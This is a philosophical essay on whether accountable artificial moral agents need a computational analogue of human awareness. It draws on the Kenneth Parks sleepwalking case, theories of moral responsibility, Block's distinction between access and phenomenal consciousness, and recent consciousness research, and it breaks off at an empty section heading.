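# Whether accountable artificial moral agents need a computational analogue of human awareness

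## The question and the terms it turns on

An artificial moral agent is a machine or program that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Machines already do things with morally serious effects on roads, in hospitals and in war. The open question is what a machine would need before people could properly blame or praise it, as well as the people who build and use it. Awareness may be one requirement, because people ordinarily excuse someone who had no idea what he was doing. If that excuse also applies to machines, an accountable machine would need something that plays the role awareness plays in a person.

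In *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (2017), Bello and Bridewell asked whether developing accountable artificial moral agents would require a computational analogue of human awareness. Both worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, Bello as director of its Interactive Systems Section and Bridewell as a computer scientist. They designed ARCADIA, an attention-driven cognitive system (a program that models several mental capacities working together). They were writing for other AI researchers and objected to how those researchers had come to use the word "agent".

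Bello and Bridewell mainly criticised the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, on which a rational agent selects the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. They objected that this presupposes a complete description of the situation, whereas agents often have to act when they cannot quantify their uncertainty or when their model of the world fails. Their other objection, which matters more here, was that the definition leaves out personal accountability, which goes together with agency in law and in ordinary talk. Under the definition, someone who drives across town and kills a relative counts as an agent whether awake or asleep. Kenneth Parks did this while asleep and was acquitted in a Canadian case. An older definition by the AI pioneer Allen Newell, on which an agent has a body, goals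 and a stock of actions and picks the actions that attain the goals, does not distinguish the two cases either.

This criticism is a little unfair to the textbook, since a definition of rational choice can be good for engineering even if it can't be used to decide who is to blame. But the objection does apply to anyone who argues that because a program is an agent in the engineering sense, it is answerable for what it does.

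The reasoning behind the 2017 question starts with a sleepwalker, who is not accountable because he is unaware of his actions and unable to veto them. Bello and Bridewell infer that an AI agent is not accountable either if it has nothing like the difference between conscious and unconscious content. Accountability therefore seems to need awareness. But human awareness has obscure causes and contents that are "barely understood", so engineers who had to reproduce all of it could not expect a ready solution. The reasoning ends with the conjecture that awareness may have an informational component, which makes information available to the agent for choice and control whether or not the agent feels anything, and that this component may be enough to support accountability. If so, a program could have what it needs to be accountable.

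Bello and Bridewell describe themselves as optimists at this point, and the word fits, because they propose the last step more than they defend it. They then set out three levels of control that an agent might have and maintain that even a thin notion of awareness, defined as levels of information availability, separates the waking killer from the sleeping one. That may be right, but the larger question would remain open, because a feature can distinguish two human beings, who have much else in common, without being all that a machine would need to be accountable.

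### Moral agents, causes and excuses

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A cashier, for example, acts for a moral reason when she runs after a customer to return a forgotten banknote because keeping it would be theft. Her till calculates the correct change without acting for any such reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry reports the usual view that normal adults have the powers a responsible agent needs and that very young children and non-human animals lack them.

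Writers disagree about what makes a machine a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, describe artificial moral agents as artificial entities able to do wrong and "possibly" responsible for it. The "possibly" reflects a dispute over whether moral agency requires responsibility. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count some artificial agents as moral agents that are accountable without being responsible, much as people correct a dog without holding it responsible. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, is much stricter and ties moral agency to intentionality, normative understanding and accountability. He concludes that artificial systems have no moral agency and that responsibility stays with the people who design them and delegate to them. His conclusion is debatable, but a definition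 that includes responsibility suits Bello and Bridewell's 2017 question better than one that omits it, because they wanted agents that others could hold to account.

Moral responsibility is also more than causal responsibility. A two-year-old who empties a glass of milk into a laptop has caused the damage, but we don't blame her for it. In the Stanford entry's example, an adult flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She clearly contributed to the explosion, but whether she is to blame is open to question. Machines can easily be causally responsible, as when a faulty thermostat causes a pipe to burst.

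Moral responsibility requires more than causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually name two conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that the agent had the right sort of control over the act. A bus passenger who is thrown against a stranger when the driver brakes has hurt the stranger but fails this condition. The epistemic condition requires that the agent knew or was aware of certain facts about the act, such as what she was doing and the reasons against it. The same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions because it separates influence over the outcome from freedom to choose.

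Ignorance does not always excuse, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* entry describes two cases in which a doctor transfuses the wrong type of blood. In the first, she skips the routine double-check of the patient's chart because she is hurrying to a golf game. In the second, she checks the chart, but it is wrong because of a rare laboratory error. She is equally ignorant in both cases but seems blameworthy only in the first, where her ignorance is her own fault. So the epistemic condition covers how a person came to be ignorant as well as her state of mind at the time.

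It is also unclear whether the epistemic condition requires a person to have the relevant knowledge in mind when acting. Miller, in *The Epistemic Condition*, describes the requirement as one of "knowledge or awareness", but a man can know that today is his sister's birthday and not think of it all day. If stored knowledge is enough, a machine with a large memory would meet the condition easily, but if the knowledge has to be active at the moment of choice, the condition is much harder to meet. Some philosophers doubt that there is a separate epistemic condition at all, either because the control condition already covers it or because responsibility has no such requirement. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, argues that both doubts fail.

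In the most influential account of control, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain it by reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to adjust one's conduct to them. A hypnotised man lacks this capacity because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. Fischer and Ravizza don't require the capacity to be perfect, but they do require the agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. For instance, someone who accepts one reason as sufficient should also accept a stronger one. The agent must also be able to recognise some moral reasons.

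On this account, awareness could matter to control as well as to knowledge. The *Empirical Approaches* entry describes a prominent view that conscious information reaches many different systems in the mind, and that this lets a person respond to a broad range of reasons. If so, a sleepwalker would fall short in both control and knowledge.

A machine can seem to meet both conditions without deserving moral praise. The same entry considers a program that has learned to play the Atari game Space Invaders. The program adjusts flexibly to circumstances in pursuit of its aim, which many philosophers consider central to control, and it has information about which actions are available and which are likely to succeed. Yet nobody thinks it deserves moral praise for saving the Earth's cities in the game. The entry suggests four things that might be missing: long-term projects, a moral sense, consciousness,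 and control over its own aims. Even a perfect analogue of awareness would not make the program a better candidate for praise if it still pursued only a high score.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a healthy man in a hurry parks in a space reserved for disabled drivers. Someone who learns of it may think this is typical of him and shows how little other people's needs matter to him. She may ask him why he did it and expect an answer he is prepared to defend. Or she may resent him, tell him so, and be glad when the city fines him. All three reactions treat him as responsible, but for different things and in different ways.

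In a 1996 article, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. Accountability involves other people, who make demands on her and respond adversely when she does not meet them. Levy restates Watson's point in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, saying that someone is accountable for an action if it is fair for her to receive sanctions or benefits because of it. Accountability therefore raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. Watson's example is a wrongdoer who grew up in conditions that made it overwhelmingly difficult to develop respect for the standards he later broke. The cruelty of his acts is really his, but it is less clear that others may treat him exactly as they would treat someone who had every chance to learn better.

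Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that the middle reaction, the demand for reasons, identifies a distinct kind of responsibility. On his view, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns her evaluative judgments, and accountability concerns how much regard she has for others. In a later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, Shoemaker applied this to people with conditions such as dementia, psychopathy and clinical depression, about whom most of us have mixed feelings. He explained these feelings by arguing that each kind of responsibility requires its own set of capacities, and a person can have one set without another.

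Attributionists, among them T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, do not accept this division. They hold that once an act properly reflects a person's judgments and attitudes, others may hold her accountable for it without any further test of fairness or control. Their critics reply that this makes blame too much like a bad grade. If Shoemaker is right, a program might one day give and defend its reasons, and so be answerable, even though it would be senseless to resent or punish it. Attributionists would find it harder to accept that a program could be answerable but not accountable.

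Bello and Bridewell are concerned with accountability, since their leading case is a homicide trial in which the issue was whether a court could justly punish. An agent is accountable in this sense if it is properly answerable to others for its conduct and open to praise, blame or sanction for it. This is the most demanding of the three notions, largely because of the word "properly", since people can blame things that are not accountable, such as a printer.

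### Awake, aware, and feeling something

"Awareness" is at least as ambiguous as "responsibility", and "consciousness", which writers often use interchangeably with "awareness", may be more so. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Consciousness* (2026), the term's meanings still range from wakefulness to what it is like to have a particular experience.

Being awake is a condition of a whole creature, and philosophers call it creature consciousness. Being aware of something is a relation between a creature and a particular thing or fact. In *Kinds of Consciousness*, Berger gives the example of his own reader, who is awake and aware of the sentence on the page but unaware of the wall behind her. Being awake and being aware of something can each occur without the other. A driver who is wide awake may be unaware that she has just passed a school sign, and a lucid dreamer is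 aware that he is dreaming while he is asleep.

The epistemic condition concerns which facts an agent was aware of. The doctor with the misleading chart was awake throughout, but that does not make her blameworthy. When sleep excuses someone, it does so because it impairs his awareness of the facts and of his own conduct. It would therefore be a mistake to look for something in a computer that corresponds to waking up. The fact that a program has run without interruption for a year does not show which facts about its own actions it can take into account.

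There is still the matter of what being aware of a fact consists in, and here the standard distinction is the one drawn by Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or to have a toothache. Block concedes that he cannot define this without going in a circle and can only point to examples. Access consciousness he can define. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use

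1. as a premise in reasoning,
2. in the rational control of action, and
3. in the rational control of speech.

The three conditions are together sufficient, but Block does not treat the third as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees, which have no language, have access-conscious states.

Experience and access usually occur together, so Block uses examples to distinguish them. For experience without access, he describes a person deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. Block says she was experiencing the noise all along, but it became available to her thinking only at noon. For access without experience, he starts from blindsight. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when made to guess, they can reliably say whether a line there is vertical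 or horizontal. They do not use this information unprompted, so they lack access as well as experience. Block then imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself. He simply knows that there is a horizontal line, the way some people just know what time it is, and he can reason and act on that knowledge, though he says that seeing the line feels like nothing. Block claimed only that the idea of such a person makes sense, not that any exist, and some philosophers would dispute even that claim.

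Block wanted to expose the fallacy of inferring, from blindsight patients' inability to use information about a stimulus they are not conscious of, that the function of experience is to make information usable. These patients lack both experience of the stimulus and access to the information, and the missing access alone may explain why they cannot use it. An argument from sleepwalking risks the same mistake. Even if a sleepwalker is not accountable because he is unaware, he may lack both experience of what he is doing and the ability to bring it to bear on his reasoning and choices. The excuse by itself does not show which of these excuses him. Bello and Bridewell do not cite Block, but their "informational component" is very close to his access consciousness, and they in effect conjecture that accountability depends on access rather than experience. A machine that proved them right would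 be something like a superblindsighter about everything, including itself, with access to the information but no experience of it.

### The possible answers

The most demanding answer to the 2017 question is that an accountable agent needs full awareness, including feeling. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, holds that it makes sense to attribute accountability only to conscious beings, because praise and punishment are rational responses only to something that can experience states like pride and shame. Behdadi and Munthe find two arguments for this requirement in the literature. The first is that an agent without compassion, moral emotions and a conscious grasp of values would lack the competence to assess a situation as morality demands. The second is that the practice of holding people responsible seems to lose its meaning if the wrongdoer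 cannot feel remorse. Behdadi and Munthe think the basis for the requirement looks increasingly questionable. The requirement would not exclude machines by definition, since Himma, as they note, allows that a machine sufficiently sophisticated and similar to a human being could be conscious. It would, however, make engineers wait for an explanation of experience, which Bello and Bridewell wanted to avoid.

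A less demanding answer is that usable information is enough. The most direct recent support comes from Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), which argues that phenomenal consciousness is not necessary for the key capacities of a moral agent, including action, possession of moral concepts and responsiveness to moral reasons. This argument is about agency, and accountability may require more. Semler seems to recognize the difference in a companion piece, *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), which argues that because artificial moral agents lack phenomenal consciousness, they differ from human ones in moral status and affect. Semler argues that these two asymmetries bear on responsibility and give grounds for reserving certain decisions for human beings.

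Finally, accountability may require neither feeling nor available information. Floridi and Sanders reach a position like this by weakening what accountability means. Others keep the ordinary meaning and argue from human lapses. In a case that the *Empirical Approaches* entry takes from Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas, Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to the office, gets absorbed in thoughts about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. He was not aware of failing anyone as he passed it, yet he seems to owe an apology. The philosopher George Sher used the name "searchlight view" for the idea that agents are responsible only for what they are consciously aware of. Semler reports that Sher found this idea in many moral theories and argued against it.

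Anyone who gives the informational answer therefore has to defend two claims. The first is that an agent with no usable information about what it is doing is never accountable, despite Randy. The second is that an agent with such information but no feelings is sometimes accountable, despite Himma.

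## The argument from the sleepwalker

In the spring of 1987 Kenneth Parks was 23, lived in the Toronto area and had just lost his job. He had started betting on horses the summer before and had stolen about $30,000 from his employer to cover his losses. His wife's parents, Barbara Ann and Denis Woods, stood by him, and Barbara Ann called him a "gentle giant". He planned to visit them on Sunday 24 May to explain his debts.

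*Homicidal Somnambulism* (Broughton, Billings and colleagues, 1994), a medical case report, reconstructs what happened instead. Parks did not sleep on Friday night. On Saturday he played rugby and quarrelled with his wife, and at about 1:30 on Sunday morning he fell asleep on the couch in front of the television. He then put on his shoes and jacket, left home without locking the door, drove 23 km to the Woodses' house, strangled Denis Woods unconscious, and beat and stabbed Barbara Ann Woods to death. At 4:15 he arrived at a police station with severed tendons in both hands and told the officers he thought he had killed some people.

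Parks remembered very little of this. His first memory after the couch was of his mother-in-law's frightened face. After that he had only fragments, such as calling out to the children upstairs and noticing in the car that he was holding a knife. He felt no pain in his hands until he had been at the police station for several minutes. His account of what he could and could not recall stayed the same in at least seven interviews with doctors, psychologists, police and lawyers.

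The doctors considered epilepsy, drugs, psychosis and deliberate murder with an invented story before they turned to sleepwalking. Parks's brain scan and EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) were normal, four psychiatrists found depression and anxiety but no psychosis, and nobody could find a motive. The sleep specialists were sceptical too, and repeatedly tried, without success, to lead Parks into saying things that would not fit sleepwalking. Parks had sleepwalked occasionally since childhood, and a brother had once caught him by the leg as he was about to go out of a window. Many of his relatives walked or talked in their sleep or had night terrors. Eight months after the killing, Broughton recorded Parks's sleep on two nights in the detention centre. On the first night Parks went straight from deep sleep to full wakefulness five times; the normal range is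 zero to three. Sleepwalkers often show this pattern even on nights when they stay in bed.

All this is good evidence that Parks was a sleepwalker, but weaker evidence that he was sleepwalking during the killing. Broughton and colleagues concede that formal proof is impossible in such a case. They can only guess that he drove to that house because the visit was on his mind, and that he became violent because someone got in his way. Two of Parks's lawyers and all five doctors who testified for him were also among the ten people who wrote the report. But the prosecution had its own experts in court and chose not to call them.

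### Why the courts acquitted him

Parks's lawyers argued that he had acted in a state of automatism. *The Ontario Court of Appeal Takes a New Look at Automatism* quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's earlier definition of this state as "unconscious, involuntary behavior" by someone who can act but is not conscious of what he is doing. At the trial, an expert told defence counsel that, if Parks was sleepwalking, he could not have formed an intention, appreciated what he was doing, understood the consequences or stopped. In May 1988 the jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge then acquitted him of attempted murder.

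By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the prosecution no longer disputed that Parks had been asleep. Spitz and Grant (1993) explain that the judges had to decide whether a "disease of the mind" had made his acts involuntary, in which case he could plead only insanity. In *R. v. Parks* (1992), all eight judges who took part upheld the full acquittal, though they allowed that a sleepwalker might count as insane on other medical evidence. An English court had recently accepted an insanity verdict for a sleepwalker named Burgess, who had hit a sleeping friend with a video recorder. The two courts classified sleepwalking differently, but neither treated the defendant as guilty.

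Two of the Canadian judges, still uneasy, wanted the trial judge to consider an order to keep the peace, which might have required Parks to report to a sleep specialist. The other six refused, partly because such an order would restrict the liberty of a man who had just been acquitted. But even the two uneasy judges treated whether Parks was to blame and whether other people needed protection from him as separate questions. The same distinction applies to machines, since an operator can have good reason to shut down a dangerous program without thinking it guilty.

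Justice La Forest gave the most precise explanation of the acquittal. Lawyers call automatism a defence, he wrote, but it is really "a sub-set of the voluntariness requirement", and so belongs to the conduct part of a crime rather than the guilty mind. A court that finds no voluntary act does not need to ask what the accused knew or intended. Responsibility usually requires both control and knowledge, and the court excused Parks for lacking control rather than knowledge. But the law does not fully separate the two, because it treats being unconscious of an act as one way of lacking control over it. The judgment quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who counted both a spasm and an act by a person "who is not conscious of what he is doing" as involuntary.

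### The argument in steps

Bello and Bridewell put their argument from this case into one conditional sentence. Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Parks was not accountable for the killing.
2. During the killing he was unaware of what he was doing and could not veto it.
3. He was not accountable because he was unaware of his acts and could not veto them.
4. An AI agent with no analogue of the difference between conscious and unconscious content is likewise unaware of its acts and unable to veto them.
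5. So such an agent is not accountable either.

The argument depends on premise 3, which they do not state. Parks was also 23 and in debt, but we can't conclude anything from that about other young debtors.

Their second requirement is that an accountable agent must have "reliable mechanisms" for bringing its behaviour into line with the desires and obligations it has consciously considered. Awareness alone would not be enough, since the bus passenger thrown against a stranger knows what is happening but can't help it. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, had already simulated something like this in a robot with an obligation to help wounded comrades. Whenever the robot intends to help one, a virus takes over its actions and makes it attack him instead. In the first version, the robot perceives everything that happens, including its own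 attack, but can't stop itself. In another version, it has rules for monitoring and controlling its own actions, and it foils the virus.

The claim that Parks was not accountable is the easiest to accept, although his acquittal does not quite establish it. Once the defence had produced some evidence of automatism, the prosecution had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, so the jury could acquit Parks if it thought he might have been asleep. The judgment also quotes an earlier opinion that automatism should not excuse an accused who brought it on through fault or negligence. If Parks had hurt someone in his sleep before and had then stayed up for two nights without warning his family, people could reasonably blame him for that. But he had no history of violence, asleep or awake, so this complication does not arise. If the doctors were wrong about him, one could still make the argument with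 an imaginary sleepwalker who did the same things.

### What sleepwalkers experience

The claim that he was unaware is harder to assess, because scientists' understanding of sleepwalking has changed since the trial. In the 1960s, EEG recordings showed that sleepwalking begins in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, which researchers then believed to be largely dreamless. They came to see the sleepwalker as an automaton. One defence expert told the court that in this stage the cortex, which controls thought and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma".

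*Adult NREM Parasomnias*, a review of sleepwalking and related disorders, describes a patient whose doctors recorded an episode using electrodes inside the brain. Areas of the cortex involved in movement were active much as in waking life, while areas at the front and side that combine information from other parts of the brain showed the slow waves of deep sleep.

Researchers have also begun to ask sleepwalkers what they experience, and to ask straight away, before the memory fades. The most careful study comes from the group of the neurologist Francesca Siclari. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, recorded 22 patients during a normal night and again by day after 25 hours without sleep, when they also played sounds to provoke episodes. After each episode an examiner called the patient by name and asked about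 the latest experience. Three experts agreed on 75 episodes, and the team obtained interviews after 57 of them:

| What the patient reported | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An experience, with its content | 32 | 56% |
| An experience, but no memory of its content | 14 | 25% |
| No experience | 11 | 19% |

In many of the experiences, the patient was trying to prevent some danger. One patient had to save ladybugs from dying, and another thought a piece of furniture was coming down from the ceiling. In 15 of the 32 cases, the patient's description clearly matched the behaviour the examiners had seen. Other patients were wrong about their own behaviour. One, who reported no experience, said he had only turned over in bed, when he had sat up looking frightened.

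The EEG recordings suggest that having an experience and remembering it depend on different parts of the brain. Episodes with an experience followed increased activity towards the back of the cortex, as dreams do. When patients could also describe the experience, the recordings showed more activity in a region that includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory. So Parks's amnesia is poor evidence that he felt nothing. The amnesia itself would not excuse him either, because a robber who loses his memory of the robbery in a later car crash is still guilty of it. Any excuse for Parks must depend on his state during the attack.

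In a newer American study, *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes* (Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues, 2026), some patients even knew what they were doing. The study recorded 79 episodes in 20 people, including many of sleep-talking. Patients reported an experience in 33% of episodes when they woke confused and made only simple movements, and in 61% when their movements were larger and more purposeful. Of the 36 episodes with an experience, 15 included awareness of the behaviour, and 11 experiences concerned the laboratory or the study. In their review *Conscious experiences during non-rapid eye movement sleep parasomnias*, Castelnovo, Siclari and colleagues (2024) estimate that adults recall being conscious in about 50–60% of episodes if asked at once.

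Applying these figures directly to Parks would be rash. The episodes that Cataldi and colleagues recorded lasted 29 seconds on average, and none of the patients left the bed. Parks's episode must have lasted at least 25 minutes. If more complex behaviour goes with more experience, as the American figures suggest, Parks may well have experienced something, but nobody has recorded an episode like his. Still, the studies undermine any argument that assumes sleepwalkers are unconscious.

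Suppose, then, that Parks was dreaming vividly and thought he was fighting off an attacker. Something similar seems to have happened to a medieval Silesian woodcutter whose case Broughton and colleagues retell. He woke abruptly after a few hours' sleep, thought he saw an intruder at the foot of the bed, took up his axe and killed his wife. He presumably felt terror, but he lacked the information that there was no intruder and that his wife was lying beside him. I doubt many people would blame him more than they would blame a sleepwalker who felt nothing.

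This suggests that the sleepwalker lacks access rather than feeling. He may experience a great deal, but he can't use what he knows about the people in front of him, the information available to his senses, or the norms he lives by. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither research team tested whether patients could apply a norm or stop themselves during an episode. Feeling may still be relevant to accountability. The woodcutter's case shows that an agent can have feelings without being accountable, but it leaves open whether an agent without feelings could be accountable.

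### Awareness or control

Either ignorance or lack of control can excuse someone on its own. Parks seems to have lacked both awareness and control, so we cannot tell from his case which one matters.

Neil Levy thinks the two faults in Parks are really one. He and the philosopher Tim Bayne discussed such cases, which they call global automatism, in a 2004 article on consciousness, control and character. *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (Caruso 2015) summarises the account of Parks in Levy's later book. To explain how a sleeping man could drive across a city, Levy says he was following action scripts, chains of movements so well practised that each one triggers the next, as when an experienced driver changes gear. Another of his examples is a woman who took a sleeping pill, got up in the night, sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks,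 and remembered none of it.

Scripts can respond only to the features of the world that practice has built into them, such as the layout of the streets. On Levy's account, Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop, so these facts could not interact with his beliefs, commitments and goals. Levy concludes that the attack did not express Parks's attitudes and that Parks lacked the control that responsibility requires. Some reason might have stopped him, but he did not respond to reasons in the regular, understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza demand. Lack of awareness therefore excuses Parks largely because it deprived him of control.

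This is the best defence of premise 3, but the scripts explain Parks's driving better than the stabbing. He had driven many times, but he had no practice in stabbing people. Newer sleep research adds to the difficulty, because a patient trying to save imaginary ladybugs is not following a familiar routine. Levy's conclusion can still hold, because he requires awareness of the facts as the agent takes them to be. A dreamer who believes he is defending his family is aware of a reason that would make his act right and of nothing that would make it wrong, so he has an excuse that doesn't depend on his following a script.

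Bello and Bridewell explain the case in a similar way. They write that if Parks's actions and norms had been open to deliberation, he could have evaluated and vetoed what he was doing. That is plausible, but it is a guess about a sleeping brain. Sleep may have disabled his ability to stop as well as keeping the facts from him, in which case knowing the facts would only have left him watching in horror. This is presumably why they also need the second requirement.

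That requirement has two problems of its own. It concerns desires and obligations that the agent has *consciously considered*, so an agent that fails the first requirement automatically fails this one too. It also doesn't specify how reliable the mechanisms must be. Parks's conduct while awake illustrates the difficulty. He gave up gambling for several weeks and then started again, and he twice forged his wife's signature to get money. This was badly out of line with what he had resolved to do, yet few people would deny that he was accountable for the forgeries. "Reliable" must therefore mean something well short of always working, and how far short is a question about human weakness of will as much as about machines.

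### From a sleeping man to a machine

The step to AI agents is the weakest part of the argument. Parks was a normal adult whose capacities had shut down for part of a night. The next morning he could understand what he had done, grieve over it and answer questions about it. People excused him as someone who normally had these capacities. Comparing a program that never had them to someone who temporarily lost them may mislead.

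One might reply that this strengthens the case against the program. If even a fully developed moral agent stops being accountable when he loses awareness, surely something that never had it is not accountable either. But this follows only if awareness is necessary for every kind of agent, and is not just the way humans meet some more general need. A diver who loses his air supply will drown, but it doesn't follow that fish need air tanks, because they get the oxygen they need in another way.

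Levy treats the wide reach of conscious information as an empirical finding about human minds, not as part of what it means to be conscious of something. A machine need not work this way. A small delivery robot could keep all its information in one store, with no distinction between conscious and unconscious content, and before each movement check the planned action against all of that information and all its rules. Unlike Parks, it would have no information cut off from the process that selects its actions, and it could cancel an action that breaks a rule. Premise 4 is therefore false of this robot. It may still fail to be accountable for many reasons other than a resemblance to a sleepwalker.

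Bello and Bridewell could answer that such a robot is possible only because its world is so small. An agent in an open-ended world can't check everything against everything, so it must select some information for deliberation and leave the rest to routine, which will give it something like the human division. They may well be right, but this is an argument from limited computing resources, and the sleepwalker case doesn't support it.

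The Parks case supports a narrower claim. An agent is not accountable for an act if the relevant facts and norms could not affect whether the agent did it, unless the agent was at fault for being in that condition. This applies to Parks and the woodcutter, whether or not either of them felt anything. It also applies to any program whose choice of action cannot be affected by information about what it is doing and whom it is harming, even if its memory contains that information.

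## How far human awareness is understood

Bello and Bridewell said in passing that the root causes of awareness are "nebulous" and its contents barely understood. Scientists have detailed theories of how awareness arises, but they disagree about which one is right and even about what such a theory should explain.

### Four theories

Suppose a woman is reading on the sofa when something starts to burn in the kitchen. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, she becomes aware of the smell in five steps:

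1. Many specialised processes, or modules, work in parallel outside her awareness. One analyses smells while others follow the text, keep her upright and register the traffic.
2. The modules compete to get their information into a shared workspace, which can hold very little at once. A strong signal helps, and so does attention.
3. The smell wins. Activity carrying this information suddenly grows and spreads across distant parts of the brain, an event neuroscientists call ignition.
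4. The workspace broadcasts the information to all the modules. She can now remember the pan she left on the stove, say that something is burning, and get up.
5. Other information takes the place of the smell, and the cycle starts again.

On this theory, the broadcast makes her conscious of the smell. Before the broadcast, the smell might have made her wrinkle her nose, but she could not have reasoned from it.

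A program can do all of this, and Baars took the idea partly from AI programs of the 1970s, in which separate expert routines posted their results on a shared "blackboard". According to the review *Illuminating consciousness* (2026), the modern version, global neuronal workspace theory, mainly explains access consciousness and explains less about why access should feel like anything. That makes it the most useful of the four theories for finding an informational component of awareness, and Levy draws on it in his account of responsibility.

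Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is meant to explain subjective experience itself. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. This degree is called phi. A digital camera's sensor has millions of light detectors, but its phi is zero because each detector works independently. Tononi and his colleagues expect the highest phi in the human brain to be towards the back of the cortex. Phi is a property of the physical machine, so under this theory no program is enough to make a computer conscious, and two computers running the same software could differ in consciousness. Tononi thinks ordinary computer chips would have hardly any, even if they simulated a brain.

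Higher-order theories distinguish being in a mental state from being aware of being in it. A driver who steers round a pothole while planning dinner must have seen the pothole, but on these theories she saw it consciously only if her mind also represented her as seeing it. In one version, perceptual reality monitoring, a mechanism classifies activity in the brain's sensory areas as coming either from the world or from imagination and noise. A program could monitor its own signals in this way.

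Attention schema theory, by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, proposes that the brain keeps a rough model of its own attention to help control it, just as it keeps a rough model of the arm to move it well. The model of attention leaves out the neurons and depicts attention as a kind of inner grasp of things. According to the theory, when people report that they are aware of an apple, they are describing what is in this model. A program could also have a model of its own attention, and it would presumably produce similar reports.

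So a program could satisfy three of the four theories. That would make it conscious only if the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of. Philosophers call this assumption computational functionalism.

### The Cogitate experiment

For years researchers mostly tested their own theories of consciousness, and the results depended heavily on the methods they chose. The Cogitate Consortium tried to avoid this with a joint test of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. Leading proponents of both theories, including Tononi, agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers with no stake in either theory then collected and analysed the data (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

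The 256 participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, the left or the right. Participants had to spot two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. Half of the other pictures came from categories irrelevant to the current task, so the researchers could separate the effects of seeing a picture from those of doing the task. The team scanned 120 people with functional MRI, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients.

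| What the test examined | Global neuronal workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | Predicted the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. True of a picture's category, but not of its identity and hardly of its orientation | Predicted the back of the cortex. True of category and orientation, and adding data from the front did not help |
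| How long the activity lasts | Predicted a burst at the front when a picture appears and another when it vanishes. The second burst was missing | Predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture stays. True of category, but not of orientation |
| Which areas work in step | Predicted a brief link between the front and the areas that recognise faces or objects. Absent from the planned analysis, present in an exploratory one | Predicted a lasting link among visual areas at the back. The links were brief |

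The missing second burst is the biggest problem for the workspace theory. A person's experience changes when a face gives way to a blank screen, so the workspace should have responded, yet none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Weak instruments can't easily explain this, because the team found such responses elsewhere in the brain. The failure to find the lasting link is less conclusive, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, where one end of the link should have been.

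Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) says that neither central prediction fully held up, and argues that the deeper problem lies in the measurements.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about machines. It tested where and when activity occurs in the brain, and its designers accept that a theorist could give up the proposed brain areas and keep the computational core. Only that core is relevant to a program, which has no prefrontal cortex. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so the study did not compare conscious with unconscious content, the distinction Bello and Bridewell wanted a machine to have.

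In February 2026, another group set out experiments to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Animal studies can record single neurons, which the human study did not do, but the protocol is only a plan, so it doesn't yet favour either theory.

In October 2026, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, a past president and the president-elect of the main scientific association for consciousness research, argued in the journal *Neuron* that grand theories of consciousness had not proved useful. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that their working title had been "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit". Researchers also disagree about what awareness contains. *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness*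 (2026), an essay in The Transmitter, attributes the field's impasse to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, researchers have been trying to explain something that people do not have.

Bello and Bridewell's remark is therefore still accurate about experience, but it is too pessimistic about access. Global workspace theory may be wrong about the brain and still give an engineer a workable design for getting one piece of information to every process that could use it.

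### Checking machines against the theories

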